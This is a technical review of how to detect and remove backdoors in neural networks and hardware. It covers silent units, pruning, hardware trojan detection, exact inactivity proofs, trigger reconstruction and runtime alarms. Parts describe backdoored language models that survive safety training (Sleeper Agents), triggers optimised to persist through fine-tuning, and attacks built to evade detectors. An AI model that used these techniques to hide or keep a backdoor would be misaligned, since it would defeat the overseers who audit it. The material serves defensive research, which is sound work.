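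Removing heads by gradient worked less well on chat models than on BERT. It left an average attack success rate of 31% and lowered Llama 3.1's MT-Bench score from 7.9 to 3.0. PURE had similar problems. Both methods were designed for classifiers, and Li, Han and colleagues had to adapt them to models that write text, so better settings might have improved the results.

Safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of safe behaviour, was a stronger alternative to DeCNIP. On Gemma 2, it reduced attack success further than DeCNIP did and left coding ability about the same. On Qwen2.5, it almost eliminated the attacks, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 75% to 0.4%. On both Llama models, more than half of the attacks still worked.

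### Sleeper Agents and the zero-gradient argument

Backdoors can survive much more extensive safety training than this. In their 2024 Sleeper Agents study, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a trigger was present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues note that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

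The zero-gradient argument could explain part of this if the safety training never included the trigger. But the survey reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. The weights involved in recognising the trigger must have changed, so their gradients can't all have been zero.

A text classifier turns each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers. If a token never appears in the fine-tuning data, its embedding gets exactly zero gradient, whatever the model's activation function. A backdoor stored in such an embedding could survive any amount of clean fine-tuning. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* tested this by giving a backdoored BERT the embeddings of a clean one. The model responded to the trigger almost exactly as before, so the backdoor was in later layers.

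The same study fine-tuned BERT on increasing amounts of clean data. Most triggers weakened at 128,000 examples, and 512,000 neutralised the attack. Repeating the same data for 25 rounds had much less effect. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher learning rate also weakened their backdoors. If the gradients for every part of the backdoor had been exactly zero, neither more data nor a higher learning rate would have made a difference. Small gradients fit these results better, as do changes elsewhere in the model that disrupt the trigger's path.

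More recent work suggests that a backdoor can survive even when clean fine-tuning updates its weights. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) optimises the trigger so that the backdoor's gradients roughly align with those for ordinary tasks. Clean training then tends to reinforce the backdoor, and the attack survived clean fine-tuning almost perfectly. This shows that an attacker can make a backdoor persist without silent neurons, but the Sleeper Agents backdoors may have persisted for a different reason.

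DeCNIP's experiments included a backdoor modelled on Sleeper Agents, with the trigger "Current year: 2024". After the same safety fine-tuning, it still worked 67% of the time in Llama 2 and 56% in Llama 3.1, but less than 10% of the time in Gemma 2 and both Qwen models. All five models have gated MLPs, so smooth activations alone can't explain why the backdoor survived in some models but not others. A more direct test would be to locate the neurons that carry the backdoor in each model and compare the gradients they receive during safety training.

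## Computer chips: treating circuits that no test has used as suspect

Chip designers have a problem much like that of a customer who receives a trained network. A processor combines the work of many engineers and suppliers, any of whom could hide a circuit in it that does nothing until a particular input arrives. In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, published seven years before *BadNets*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) proposed treating circuitry that has no effect in any of the chip's tests as a possible attack.

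The assumed attacker is a dishonest engineer, or a supplier of ready-made circuit designs, who alters the chip's design before manufacture but doesn't control the final tests. Catching the change early matters because the owner of a finished chip can't patch its circuits. Intel's recall of five million Pentium processors over a calculation bug cost $500 million.

Before a chip is manufactured, engineers simulate its design and run verification tests on it. A processor test is a sequence of instructions, and the engineers check that it leaves the right values in memory and in the registers, the processor's small internal stores. These tests can cover only a tiny part of the chip's possible behavior. Hicks and colleagues calculate that a processor with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of fast internal memory has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible states. A malicious circuit that activates only on one particular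 128-bit value will almost certainly stay inactive throughout testing.

### Finding logic that appears to do nothing

An engineer could look for lines of the design's code that no test runs, but an attacker can easily get around this. Hicks and colleagues give an example with three multiplexers, which are switches that pass on one of two signals. Good is the normal signal, Attack is the attacker's, and the control bits c₀ and c₁ set the switches:

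X = Good if c₀ = 0, otherwise Attack

Y = Good if c₁ = 0, otherwise Attack

Out = X if c₀ = 0, otherwise Y

Attack reaches the output only when both control bits are 1. Tests that set the bits to 00, 01 and 10 run every line and use both positions of every switch, yet the output is always Good.

Their algorithm, unused circuit identification, compares signals instead:

1. List every pair of signals in which data can flow from one to the other, directly or through other signals.
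2. Simulate the verification tests. At each clock cycle, compare the two signals in every pair, and drop a pair as soon as they differ, because the logic between them may have had an effect.
3. Flag the pairs that are left. In each of them, a plain wire could replace the logic in between without changing the result of any test.

If data takes several clock cycles to travel between two signals, the algorithm compares the later signal with the value the earlier one had that many cycles before.

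The example has eight pairs. If Good and Attack always carry different values, the three tests drop seven of them:

| c₀, c₁ | X | Y | Out | Pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Good | Good | Good | Attack–X, Attack–Y, Attack–Out |
| 0, 1 | Good | Attack | Good | Good–Y, Y–Out |
| 1, 0 | Attack | Good | Good | Good–X, X–Out |

Only the pair Good–Out is left. Out equals Good in every test, so the three switches between them, which contain the attack, appear to do nothing.

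A circuit is "unused" here if it has no effect, even if it is active. The attacker's signal appears at X or Y in two of the three tests, so a search for inactive wires would miss it. The closest equivalent in a neural network is the experiment by Li, Jiang and Yi, who deleted filters one at a time and measured the change in the network's errors. Pruning by average activation measures only whether a unit is active.

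The algorithm depends on thorough tests that an attacker can't add to. Added tests might make the malicious behaviour look correct, and an attack could escape detection by acting through an output that no test checks. The 2010 version also left the multiplexers' control signals out of its list of pairs, so it would have missed an attack that worked only through them.

### Removing the suspects and raising an exception

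A flagged pair may belong to a legitimate circuit that the tests happened not to exercise, so simply deleting the logic could break the chip. Hicks and colleagues built a system called BlueChip to deal with this. One of their malicious circuits shows how it works. A processor keeps a bit that records whether the current program has the operating system's full privileges. The malicious circuit sets this bit to 1 when a hidden attack signal is on, and otherwise passes on the old value. In every test the new value equals the old one, so the algorithm flags the pair. BlueChip then does the following:

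1. It connects the old value directly to the new one, which bypasses the suspicious logic.
2. It keeps the original logic's result as a separate signal that the rest of the chip does not use.
3. It adds a circuit that compares the two values and raises an exception if they differ. An exception interrupts the running program and hands control to the operating system.
4. Software in the operating system reads the interrupted instruction, works out the result that the processor's manual prescribes, and lets the program continue.

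The software runs on the same altered processor, so it must avoid the removed circuits. An early version got stuck in an endless loop because one malicious circuit responded to a particular value being stored in memory. After the exception, the software stored the same value again, which raised another exception. Hicks and colleagues then wrote software that gets the same result in a different way, for example by storing a value one byte at a time. This took them about a week and 1,759 lines of code.

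The researchers tested BlueChip on a Leon3 processor running Linux, with three malicious circuits of their own. One gave an ordinary program full privileges after a certain sequence of instructions. Another let an attacker read and write any memory location after a certain sequence of bytes, which could arrive in an email or an image on a website. The third was the trigger for an attack that runs hidden code inside the processor, but they did not build the hidden code.

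BlueChip stopped all three attacks, and the computer kept running normally after two of them. After the memory attack, the computer got stuck repeating the same exception because the malicious circuit kept its internal state when the processor cleared its unfinished work.

The number of flagged pairs fell as they added tests:

| Attack | Before testing | After the processor's own tests | After adding certification tests | After adding five custom tests | Pairs belonging to the attack |
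|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full privileges | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Memory access | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Hidden code | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

In each case, 38 of the pairs flagged at the end were harmless. Some raised exceptions during ordinary work, most often while the computer was compiling a program. In a follow-up article, Hicks and colleagues reported a worst case of one exception every 200 milliseconds. Many of the harmless pairs involved the switch between ordinary programs and the operating system, which may be the part of the processor that the tests covered least.

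The slowdown was small. Handling the exceptions slowed programs by 0.3% on average, and the added hardware slowed them by about 1.4%. In the design with the memory attack, the processor's maximum clock speed also fell by 5%. These figures come from one small processor, and the analysis covered only its central part, so a larger chip with less thorough tests could have many more false alarms.

### From unused to nearly unused circuits

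Later work showed that malicious circuits don't have to look unused. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) describes FANCI, a tool that also looks for nearly unused circuits. It doesn't need verification tests, which suppliers often don't provide and a dishonest supplier could tamper with.

FANCI measures how much influence each input has on a signal. Suppose a signal depends on n inputs, each 0 or 1. The control value of one input is

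(settings of the other inputs for which flipping this input changes the signal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

An ordinary multiplexer uses two selection bits to choose one of four data inputs. Each data input affects the output only when the selection bits choose it, which is a quarter of the time, so its control value is 0.25. Flipping a selection bit switches the output to a different data input, which has a different value half the time, so the selection bit's control value is 0.5.

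Suppose an attacker adds 64 inputs that change the output only when they match a secret key. Flipping one of these inputs can matter only if the other 63 already match, so its control value is about 2⁻⁶³, or one in 10¹⁹. FANCI normally estimates control values from 32,768 random settings, so it would almost certainly record zero and expose the circuit, even though the long key hides it from ordinary tests.

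The tool then combines the control values for each signal, for example by taking their mean or median, and flags the signal if the result is below a threshold. It can also flag a signal that almost always has the same value, such as one that changes only when a 40-bit counter reaches its maximum.

FANCI can also avoid some of the false alarms raised by the older algorithm, unused circuit identification. For example, two inverters in a row turn a 0 into a 1 and back again. Unused circuit identification flags the pair because the output always equals the input. FANCI would not flag it if the rest of the circuit uses the output, because flipping the input always flips the output.

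Waksman tested FANCI on 18 designs with known malicious circuits, and it flagged at least one signal in every one. False alarms made up about 8% of signals in the group of smallest designs and less than 1% in the others. He also ran it on a processor core without a malicious circuit. With two of its measures, FANCI raised no false alarms in the 54 modules he analysed. He left out the two largest modules because he estimated they would take thousands of hours on a single laptop core.

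The false alarms tend to come from legitimate circuits that are rarely active, such as the top bit of a large counter or the logic that detects division by zero. Waksman expects engineers to recognise most of these when they read the design.

In *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe a contest in which outside research groups from several continents submitted designs with malicious circuits meant to evade FANCI. FANCI's developers had about three days to find the circuits and spent about an hour per design interpreting the tool's output. They found every circuit that was rarely active, including one triggered by a 66-bit code, but only a few of those that were often active. The chip's reset signal switched on one of the circuits they missed.

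Ordinary tests should catch a malicious circuit that is often active, so the two methods complement each other. But two of the missed circuits used the reset and clock signals, which testers may pay less attention to, as Waksman and colleagues note.

Attackers also tried to evade FANCI by adding many flip-flops, which hold a bit until the next clock cycle. The prototype usually did not analyze logic past a flip-flop. If an attacker checks a 64-bit key with a chain of two-input AND gates and puts a flip-flop after each gate, every gate looks ordinary on its own, because both its inputs have a control value of 0.5. FANCI did not readily detect one submission that combined this approach with frequent activity. The developers say that anyone reading the design would have noticed the excessive flip-flops, but that requires manual review.

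### What counts as a test

A processor's manual defines the correct result of every instruction, so when a circuit has had no effect in any test, an engineer can write a new test that uses it and check the result. Hicks and colleagues cleared 48 harmless pairs this way with five custom tests.

For a neural network, the test is usually a sample of clean inputs. Adding more clean inputs may never activate a particular unit, and nobody has specified what that unit should do. Even if an auditor constructed an input that activated it, the input might be noise, with no correct output to compare against.

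FANCI suggests testing with random inputs instead of typical ones. In the invented digit network, units A and B are both silent on all clean images. If every pixel took a random value between 0 and 1, the four corner pixels would add up to more than 3 in one image out of 24. Among 32,768 random images, A would fire about 1,365 times and B would never fire, so this test would distinguish them.

It works only because the trigger is so small. If A instead added up 16 pixels and needed a sum above 15, it would fire on about one random image in 20 trillion. FANCI can treat such rare influence as suspicious because few harmless circuits have it, but the same rule might flag many harmless units in a network.

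### Replacing what was removed

BlueChip can remove harmless circuits without losing their function because it can use the manual to work out independently what they would have done. A pruned network has no such fallback. It gives an answer whether or not the deleted unit would have fired, with no warning to the user that the unit was needed. An auditor could add an alarm for when a silent unit fires, but would still need another way to produce the right answer.

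Liu and colleagues pointed out a different advantage of networks when they proposed fine-pruning. Training a network needs no human expertise once someone has chosen the data and the layout, so partial retraining can restore lost abilities automatically. They contrasted this with traditional software and hardware. In 2018 they knew of no way to reimplement part of a program without having a person rewrite it, though AI coding agents can now do much of that work.

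Fine-tuning, however, restores less than BlueChip does. BlueChip's software can carry out an instruction correctly even if the tests never used the removed circuit. Fine-tuning teaches a network only what is in the clean data. If a deleted unit helped to recognise a rare but legitimate kind of road sign, and the clean data include no examples of that sign, fine-tuning would not teach the network to recognise it again. Accuracy measured on similar clean data would not reveal the loss.

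### How many harmless parts are silent

In the Leon3 processor, about 1.2% of the harmless pairs were still suspect after all the tests. Neural networks seem to have far more parts that aren't needed for ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues could prune more than two-thirds of a layer's filters with little loss of clean accuracy. Voita and colleagues found that most neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model never fired on their text collection.

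These figures measure different things, since one covers pairs of signals rather than neurons and the other covers dispensable filters, which are not necessarily silent. A plausible reason for the large gap is that engineers normally add a circuit for a purpose and write tests with that purpose in mind. A network usually starts training with a fixed number of units, and ordinary training doesn't remove the ones it turns out not to need.

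If a list of suspects includes 38 harmless pairs, an engineer can look them up in the chip design's source code and work out what each one is for. But the auditor of a large language model could have many thousands of silent neurons to examine, with no source code to explain them.

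## What an audit can conclude about a unit that never fired

An auditor who runs 10,000 clean inputs through a network may find that hundreds of its units never fire. There are two good reasons to set these units aside. They output zero on every input tested, so they did not affect any answer the auditor observed. Most are also probably harmless, since Voita and colleagues found layers of an ordinary language model in which over 70% of neurons never fired on their text collection.

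The second reason holds for a single silent unit but not for all the silent units together. Suppose one network in 100 has a backdoor, and ten of the 1,000 silent units in such a network carry it. A silent unit picked at random then has a one-in-10,000 chance of belonging to a backdoor. But an auditor who ignores all 1,000 still has a one-in-100 chance of accepting a backdoored network, the same as without an audit.

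A unit's silence is also weak evidence that the network has a backdoor. If a similar network without a backdoor has about 990 silent units, finding 1,000 in the audited network is little reason for suspicion.

### What a silent sample proves

Let p be the share of ordinary inputs on which a unit fires. If the auditor draws n inputs independently, the chance that none of them activates the unit is

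(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance that a unit stays silent on all n inputs drops below 5% once p, its probability of firing on any one input, exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n silent inputs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.03%.

At a rate of 0.03%, a service that handles a million ordinary inputs a day could still activate the unit 300 times a day. The 0.03% limit also applies to only one unit, and to make the same claim about all 2,048 units of a layer at once, the auditor has to raise it to about 0.11%. The inputs must also be independent, so 10,000 frames from one video are much weaker evidence than 10,000 unrelated photographs.

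A neuron that stays silent on a large sample of ordinary inputs will probably stay silent on other ordinary inputs. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) looked for neurons that never fired, or always fired, on the training images of three standard datasets. On average, these made up 32% to 42% of the neurons, depending on the dataset. Only about 1% of them behaved differently on at least one test image.

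An attacker's trigger does not come from the same source as the training and test images. Unit A in the invented digit network never fires on a clean image, so its probability p of firing on one is zero and the bound on p is correct for any n, but A still fires on the trigger.

### Proving that a unit cannot fire

An auditor can safely ignore a unit after proving that no permitted input activates it. If the unit receives the input directly, the auditor can prove this by showing that its largest possible value before the ReLU is not positive. To find that value, the auditor sets every input with a positive weight to its maximum and every input with a negative weight to its minimum, then adds the bias to the weighted sum. The four corner pixels that units A and B receive add up to at most 4. Unit A can therefore fire, because its maximum is 4 − 3 = 1, but unit B cannot, because its maximum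 is 4 − 5 = −1.

The same calculation works for deeper layers if the auditor uses each layer's range of possible outputs as the range of permitted inputs to the next. These interval bounds are quick to compute, and an auditor who relies on them will never wrongly clear a unit. But the auditor may fail to clear a harmless one, because the bounds treat a unit's inputs as independent. Suppose one first-layer unit outputs a pixel's brightness p, another outputs 1 − p, and a second-layer unit adds the two outputs with a bias of −1.5. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the second-layer unit's value is always −0.5 and it can't fire. But each output can reach 1 on its own, so the interval bound is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the auditor can't clear the unit. Such overestimates tend to grow from layer to layer.

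An exact solver avoids them by keeping track of the whole network at once. For each unit, it uses the value y before the ReLU, the output a, an extra number c and a switch z that can only be 0 or 1:

w·x + b = y = a − c

0 ≤ a ≤ Mz

0 ≤ c ≤ M(1 − z)

M is an upper bound on both a and c, which can be obtained from interval bounds. If z is 1, c must be 0 and the output equals y. If z is 0, the output is 0 and y cannot be positive. Together the conditions describe a ReLU exactly, in a form that standard optimisation software accepts. The auditor uses the software to find the largest possible y over all permitted inputs. If this maximum is zero or less, the unit is unreachable.

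Solving a separate problem for every unit is slow, so Serra and colleagues developed a faster method:

1. Run the training images through the network and list the neurons that never fired or always fired.
2. Search for a permitted input that changes the state of as many listed neurons as possible, and remove those neurons from the list.
3. Repeat until the solver proves that no permitted input changes the state of any neuron still on the list.

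One input is enough to show that a neuron can fire, whereas a proof that it can't must cover every input. The method takes advantage of this difference, and on networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was typically 183 times faster than the researchers' earlier method.

Removing a unit that the solver has proved inactive cannot change any answer. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) prove this in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, where they also merge some units that are always active. They used the method to shrink digit classifiers with two hidden layers. Some of these had an added training penalty on the size of the weights (ℓ₁ regularisation), which pushes many weights towards zero. They trained 31 networks for each row of the table:

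| Units per layer | Penalty | Accuracy | Removed from first layer | Removed from second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 97.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.8% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 100 | None | 98.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.1% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.1% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

Without the penalty, there were no units to remove, partly because the permitted inputs included every possible 784-pixel image, even pure noise. If half of a unit's 784 weights were positive and averaged 0.05, their contributions could add up to 19.6, so only a bias of −19.6 or lower would make the unit unreachable. A unit can therefore be silent on every handwritten digit and still fire on some noise image.

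The auditor could limit the solver to a smaller set of inputs. In one experiment, Serra and colleagues required the total brightness of an image to be between 15 and 320, the range they had observed in real digits, instead of between 0 and 784. This made the solver somewhat faster. But a narrower range protects the customer only if the software rejects every image outside it. This range also would not have excluded the four-pixel trigger, which adds at most 4 to the total brightness.

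When a unit can fire, the solver also returns an input that activates it. Unit A's value is highest only when all four corner pixels equal 1, so the solver would return the exact trigger. For a unit deep in a network, the returned input might look like noise and be unrelated to the attacker's trigger.

These exact proofs work only for small networks, because in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with network size. The largest network in the 2021 experiments had two layers of 800 neurons. In one group of five CIFAR-10 networks, each with five layers of 100 neurons, four runs did not finish within three hours. For a small convolutional network, Serra and colleagues relied on a check over the training images instead of a proof.

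This method is far from able to handle the language models of 2026. They have many more neurons, and because most of these models don't use ReLU, an auditor would have to prove that a neuron's largest possible effect is too small to change any answer, for every sequence of tokens the model accepts. None of the studies of the Gaperon models attempted this.

### Forcing the unit to fire

An auditor can find out what a silent unit would do without knowing what activates it, by setting its output by hand. A method called ABS, for Artificial Brain Stimulation, is based on this idea. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), who are not the group behind fine-pruning, describe it in *ABS*. It needs only one clean image for each class:

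1. Run a clean image through the network and record every activation.
2. Raise and lower one neuron's output, hold the rest of its layer fixed, and record how the score of each class changes. Repeat for other neurons and images.
3. Select the ten neurons that most strongly favour a single class on all the images.
4. For each of these neurons, search for a small pattern that activates it and changes the other neurons in its layer as little as possible.
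5. Paste the pattern onto other clean images. If it moves nearly all of them into the same class, treat the network as backdoored.

In the digit network, forcing A to output 1 raises the score for "7" by 20 on any image, so A would be an obvious candidate. But B would also be a candidate if it had a large outgoing weight, because forcing B to fire doesn't test whether any input can activate it. The fourth step distinguishes them, since no permitted pattern activates B.

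As with Neural Cleanse, a search that follows the gradient of A's output may have no direction to move in. The auditor can instead maximise the value before the ReLU. This value rises as each corner pixel gets brighter, so the search would brighten all four until it reached the trigger.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored networks and 144 networks without a backdoor. It detected over 90% of the backdoored networks in most groups. The test included Gu and colleagues' three backdoored street-sign detectors. The reconstructed triggers worked on 97% of clean images for the yellow square, 77% for the bomb and 98% for the flower. The best pattern that ABS found in a detector without a backdoor worked on 5%.

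The gap was smaller for some other networks. In two of 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks of one type, ABS found a pattern that worked on 80% of images. Some of the patterns from clean networks looked like antlers and made the networks classify other objects as deer. Most of the dataset's deer have antlers, so these networks had learned a strong ordinary feature that could be used like a trigger. A neuron that strongly favours one class when forced to fire is therefore not necessarily part of an attack.

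Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 networks downloaded from a public collection. In one age classifier, they found a pattern that made the network assign 88% of test images to the 25–32 age group. The highest figure for the other 14 age classifiers was 57%. They could not tell whether somebody had planted a backdoor, and described the network as suspicious or at least faulty.

ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to produce the false answer. Liu, Lee and colleagues tried to break this assumption with attacks that made neurons behave more alike, or made triggered images produce activations closer to those of clean ones. When they increased the number of candidates from ten to 40, ABS still detected these networks. But Veldanda and Garg evaded ABS with a backdoor that responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks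 and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), ABS also can't handle several triggers that lead to the same class.

ABS did less well in a later comparison. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) tested it on small digit classifiers, half of which had a backdoor. ABS had an AUC of about 0.8, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. The comparison used only 50 networks, so the score could easily be off by 0.1.

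### Searching for an input that activates the unit

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests run. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. To raise coverage, a tester can alter inputs step by step to bring silent neurons closer to firing. The solver-based search by Serra and colleagues is a thorough version of this, because it continues until it has either activated a neuron or proved that no input can.

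High coverage is a poor measure of safety because it measures whether neurons have fired, not whether the network's answers were right. An altered photograph may also have no right answer.

A network can also have full coverage and a working backdoor. Suppose the digit network had a copy of unit A that responded to the opposite corner, and gave the false answer only when both units fired on the same image. Two test images, each with a different corner lit, would activate one unit each and so cover both without producing the false answer. And if a backdoor depends on a unit that outputs 2 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, the first clean image counts as covering that unit.

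Searching for triggers is harder in language models than in image models because text consists of separate tokens, which a tester cannot change by small amounts as they can a pixel's brightness. Khilar reports that in a competition to recover triggers, methods that followed gradients found about 16% of them, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences. A newer method that looks for tokens that attract unusual amounts of attention detected 36 of 41 language models with planted backdoors and raised no false alarms. These methods search for text that changes the model's behaviour and don't try to activate particular neurons.

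### Reading the trigger from the weights

An auditor can read a silent unit's weights even if its output never changes. Unit A's weights are zero except at four corner pixels, so an auditor knows where to look. In deeper layers, each weight applies to another unit's output and is much harder to interpret.

Khilar gets around this for language models by looking at what fine-tuning changed. The auditor needs the suspect model, the base model it came from and at least six ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base model, one of which serves as the reference. The method never runs the suspect model:

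1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's. Call the difference ΔW.
2. Run the base model on every token k in the vocabulary, in a few neutral contexts, and record its average internal representation x at each layer.
3. Calculate σ(k), the average size of ΔW·x over the matrices that read the token at that layer. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to the token.
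4. Compare σ(k) with its values for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, using z(k) = (σ(k) − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Take each token's highest z in the first nine layers, and report the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from among 49,152 tokens. The method needs the comparison in the fourth step because fine-tuning tends to change a model's response to the same tokens whatever the training data. The raw values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In three tests, the method found all three triggers with the comparison and none without it.

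Khilar then tried to defeat the method:

| What the attacker did | Backdoors for which the method named a trigger token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged at first, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then added harmless-looking changes to them | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep σ low for the trigger | 0 of 8 |

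In the last attack, the trigger still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. The trigger was still the top-ranked token in at least one part of each of the eight models, but not in the overall ranking. An auditor could check the top token from every part, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

The results come from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. A trace in the weights does not prove that a backdoor works. In one model, the method ranked the trigger first even though an attempt to hide the backdoor had accidentally destroyed it.

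Hossain and Oates also read only the weights, but their method classifies whole networks and does not indicate which units to examine. They reduce each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers, extract a few statistical features and train a classifier on networks known to be clean or backdoored. It scored an AUC of 0.91 on the digit networks and 0.89 on object detectors. But an auditor would need many labelled networks to train the classifier. For the digit test, Hossain and Oates trained on 400 networks, all with the same architecture, and every backdoored one had the same trigger.

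Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network and under standard assumptions, an attacker who sets the weights directly can insert a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect. But another theoretical argument suggests that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor that an attacker can plant by poisoning alone.

### Alarms while the network is in use

An auditor who can't tell in advance whether a silent unit is a backdoor can wait for it to fire. The software keeps a list of units that were silent throughout validation and raises an alarm when any of them becomes active. In the digit network, the first triggered image would set off the alarm on A in time to withhold the false answer. Adding B to the list would do no harm.

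The false alarm rate depends on how well the validation data represent normal use. The auditor can estimate it by listing the units that stay silent on one half of the data and counting how often they fire on the other half. At the rate Serra and colleagues found in a digit classifier, about six of 500 neurons that never changed state on the training images would change state on the test images. Over 10,000 test images, those six might raise only a handful of alarms. But if the camera or the customers change, many harmless units could start firing.

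An alarm can also cover units that are not silent. If it went off whenever a unit's output left the range seen in validation, it would catch the unit that normally outputs 2 but outputs 10 on the trigger. It would not catch two neurons that each stay within their usual range but fire together in an unusual combination. NIC, a method from 2019, looks for such patterns by training classifiers to recognise normal activations in each layer and normal transitions between layers. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* notes that NIC needs extensive training in advance and that an attacker who knows about it can easily evade it.

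Lasnier and colleagues report that many of the attention heads that respond to the trigger in the Gaperon models also handle ordinary French and German. They warn that if backdoors planted during pretraining generally work through a model's normal components, defences that look for abnormal activations can miss them. They suggest monitoring the components that control a known behaviour, such as the output language. This requires the auditor to know which behaviour to worry about.

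The warning may not apply to every stage of a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues found that some features in the same models fire almost exclusively on the triggers. An alarm on one of these features would work well if an auditor could identify the feature without knowing the trigger.

### Ignoring, deleting or flagging

An auditor who ignores a silent unit leaves it in the network, where it could still fire, so the auditor needs a reason to believe that it never will or that its firing would do no harm. The auditor can rely on a proof that no permitted input activates the unit, but not on the 3/n bound, which doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

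The bound is much more useful for deciding whether to delete a unit. Deletion changes an answer only if the unit would have fired. After 10,000 silent inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that deleting the unit would change at most 0.03% of answers to ordinary inputs. The same limit applies to a group of units if the auditor chooses the group using one sample and none of its members fires on 10,000 new inputs. In the convolutional networks that Serra and colleagues tested, removing all the neurons that seemed inactive in training had no net effect on accuracy, even though about 1% of them were active on some test images.

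Harm can be serious even at an average of 0.03% if the affected inputs are all of one kind. A road sign that appears in one in 5,000 photographs has about a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. A unit that helps to recognise only that sign could therefore stay silent throughout the test, and deleting it could make the network misread the sign every time. Serra and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary pruning reduces accuracy mostly on a few classes and on inputs that the original network already classified poorly.

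Deleting silent units may also leave the backdoor in place, as it did in the image classifier that Li, Yu and Yi examined. An auditor who deletes every silent unit can rule out backdoors that depend on those units, but not backdoors in the units that remain.

If the customer has enough computing power, they can run the original and pruned networks side by side. Whenever the answers differ, at least one deleted unit has fired and affected the result. On the triggered 3, the original digit network answers "7" and the pruned one correctly answers "3", but on the rare road sign, the original would be right and the pruned network wrong. A disagreement doesn't show which network is right, so a person or some other check has to decide. But unlike an alarm on every silent unit, the comparison doesn't flag firings that leave the answer unchanged.

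Flagging a unit means keeping it and looking for further evidence, which is close to what Gu and colleagues suggested in 2017. In most networks, a list of every silent unit would be too long to be useful. Auditors should rank a unit higher if forcing it to fire pushes many different inputs towards the same answer, and higher still if they find a permitted input that activates it and a pattern from that input has the same effect in other inputs. Unit A would meet all of these conditions. Unit B could meet only the first, and calculating its range would remove it from the list.
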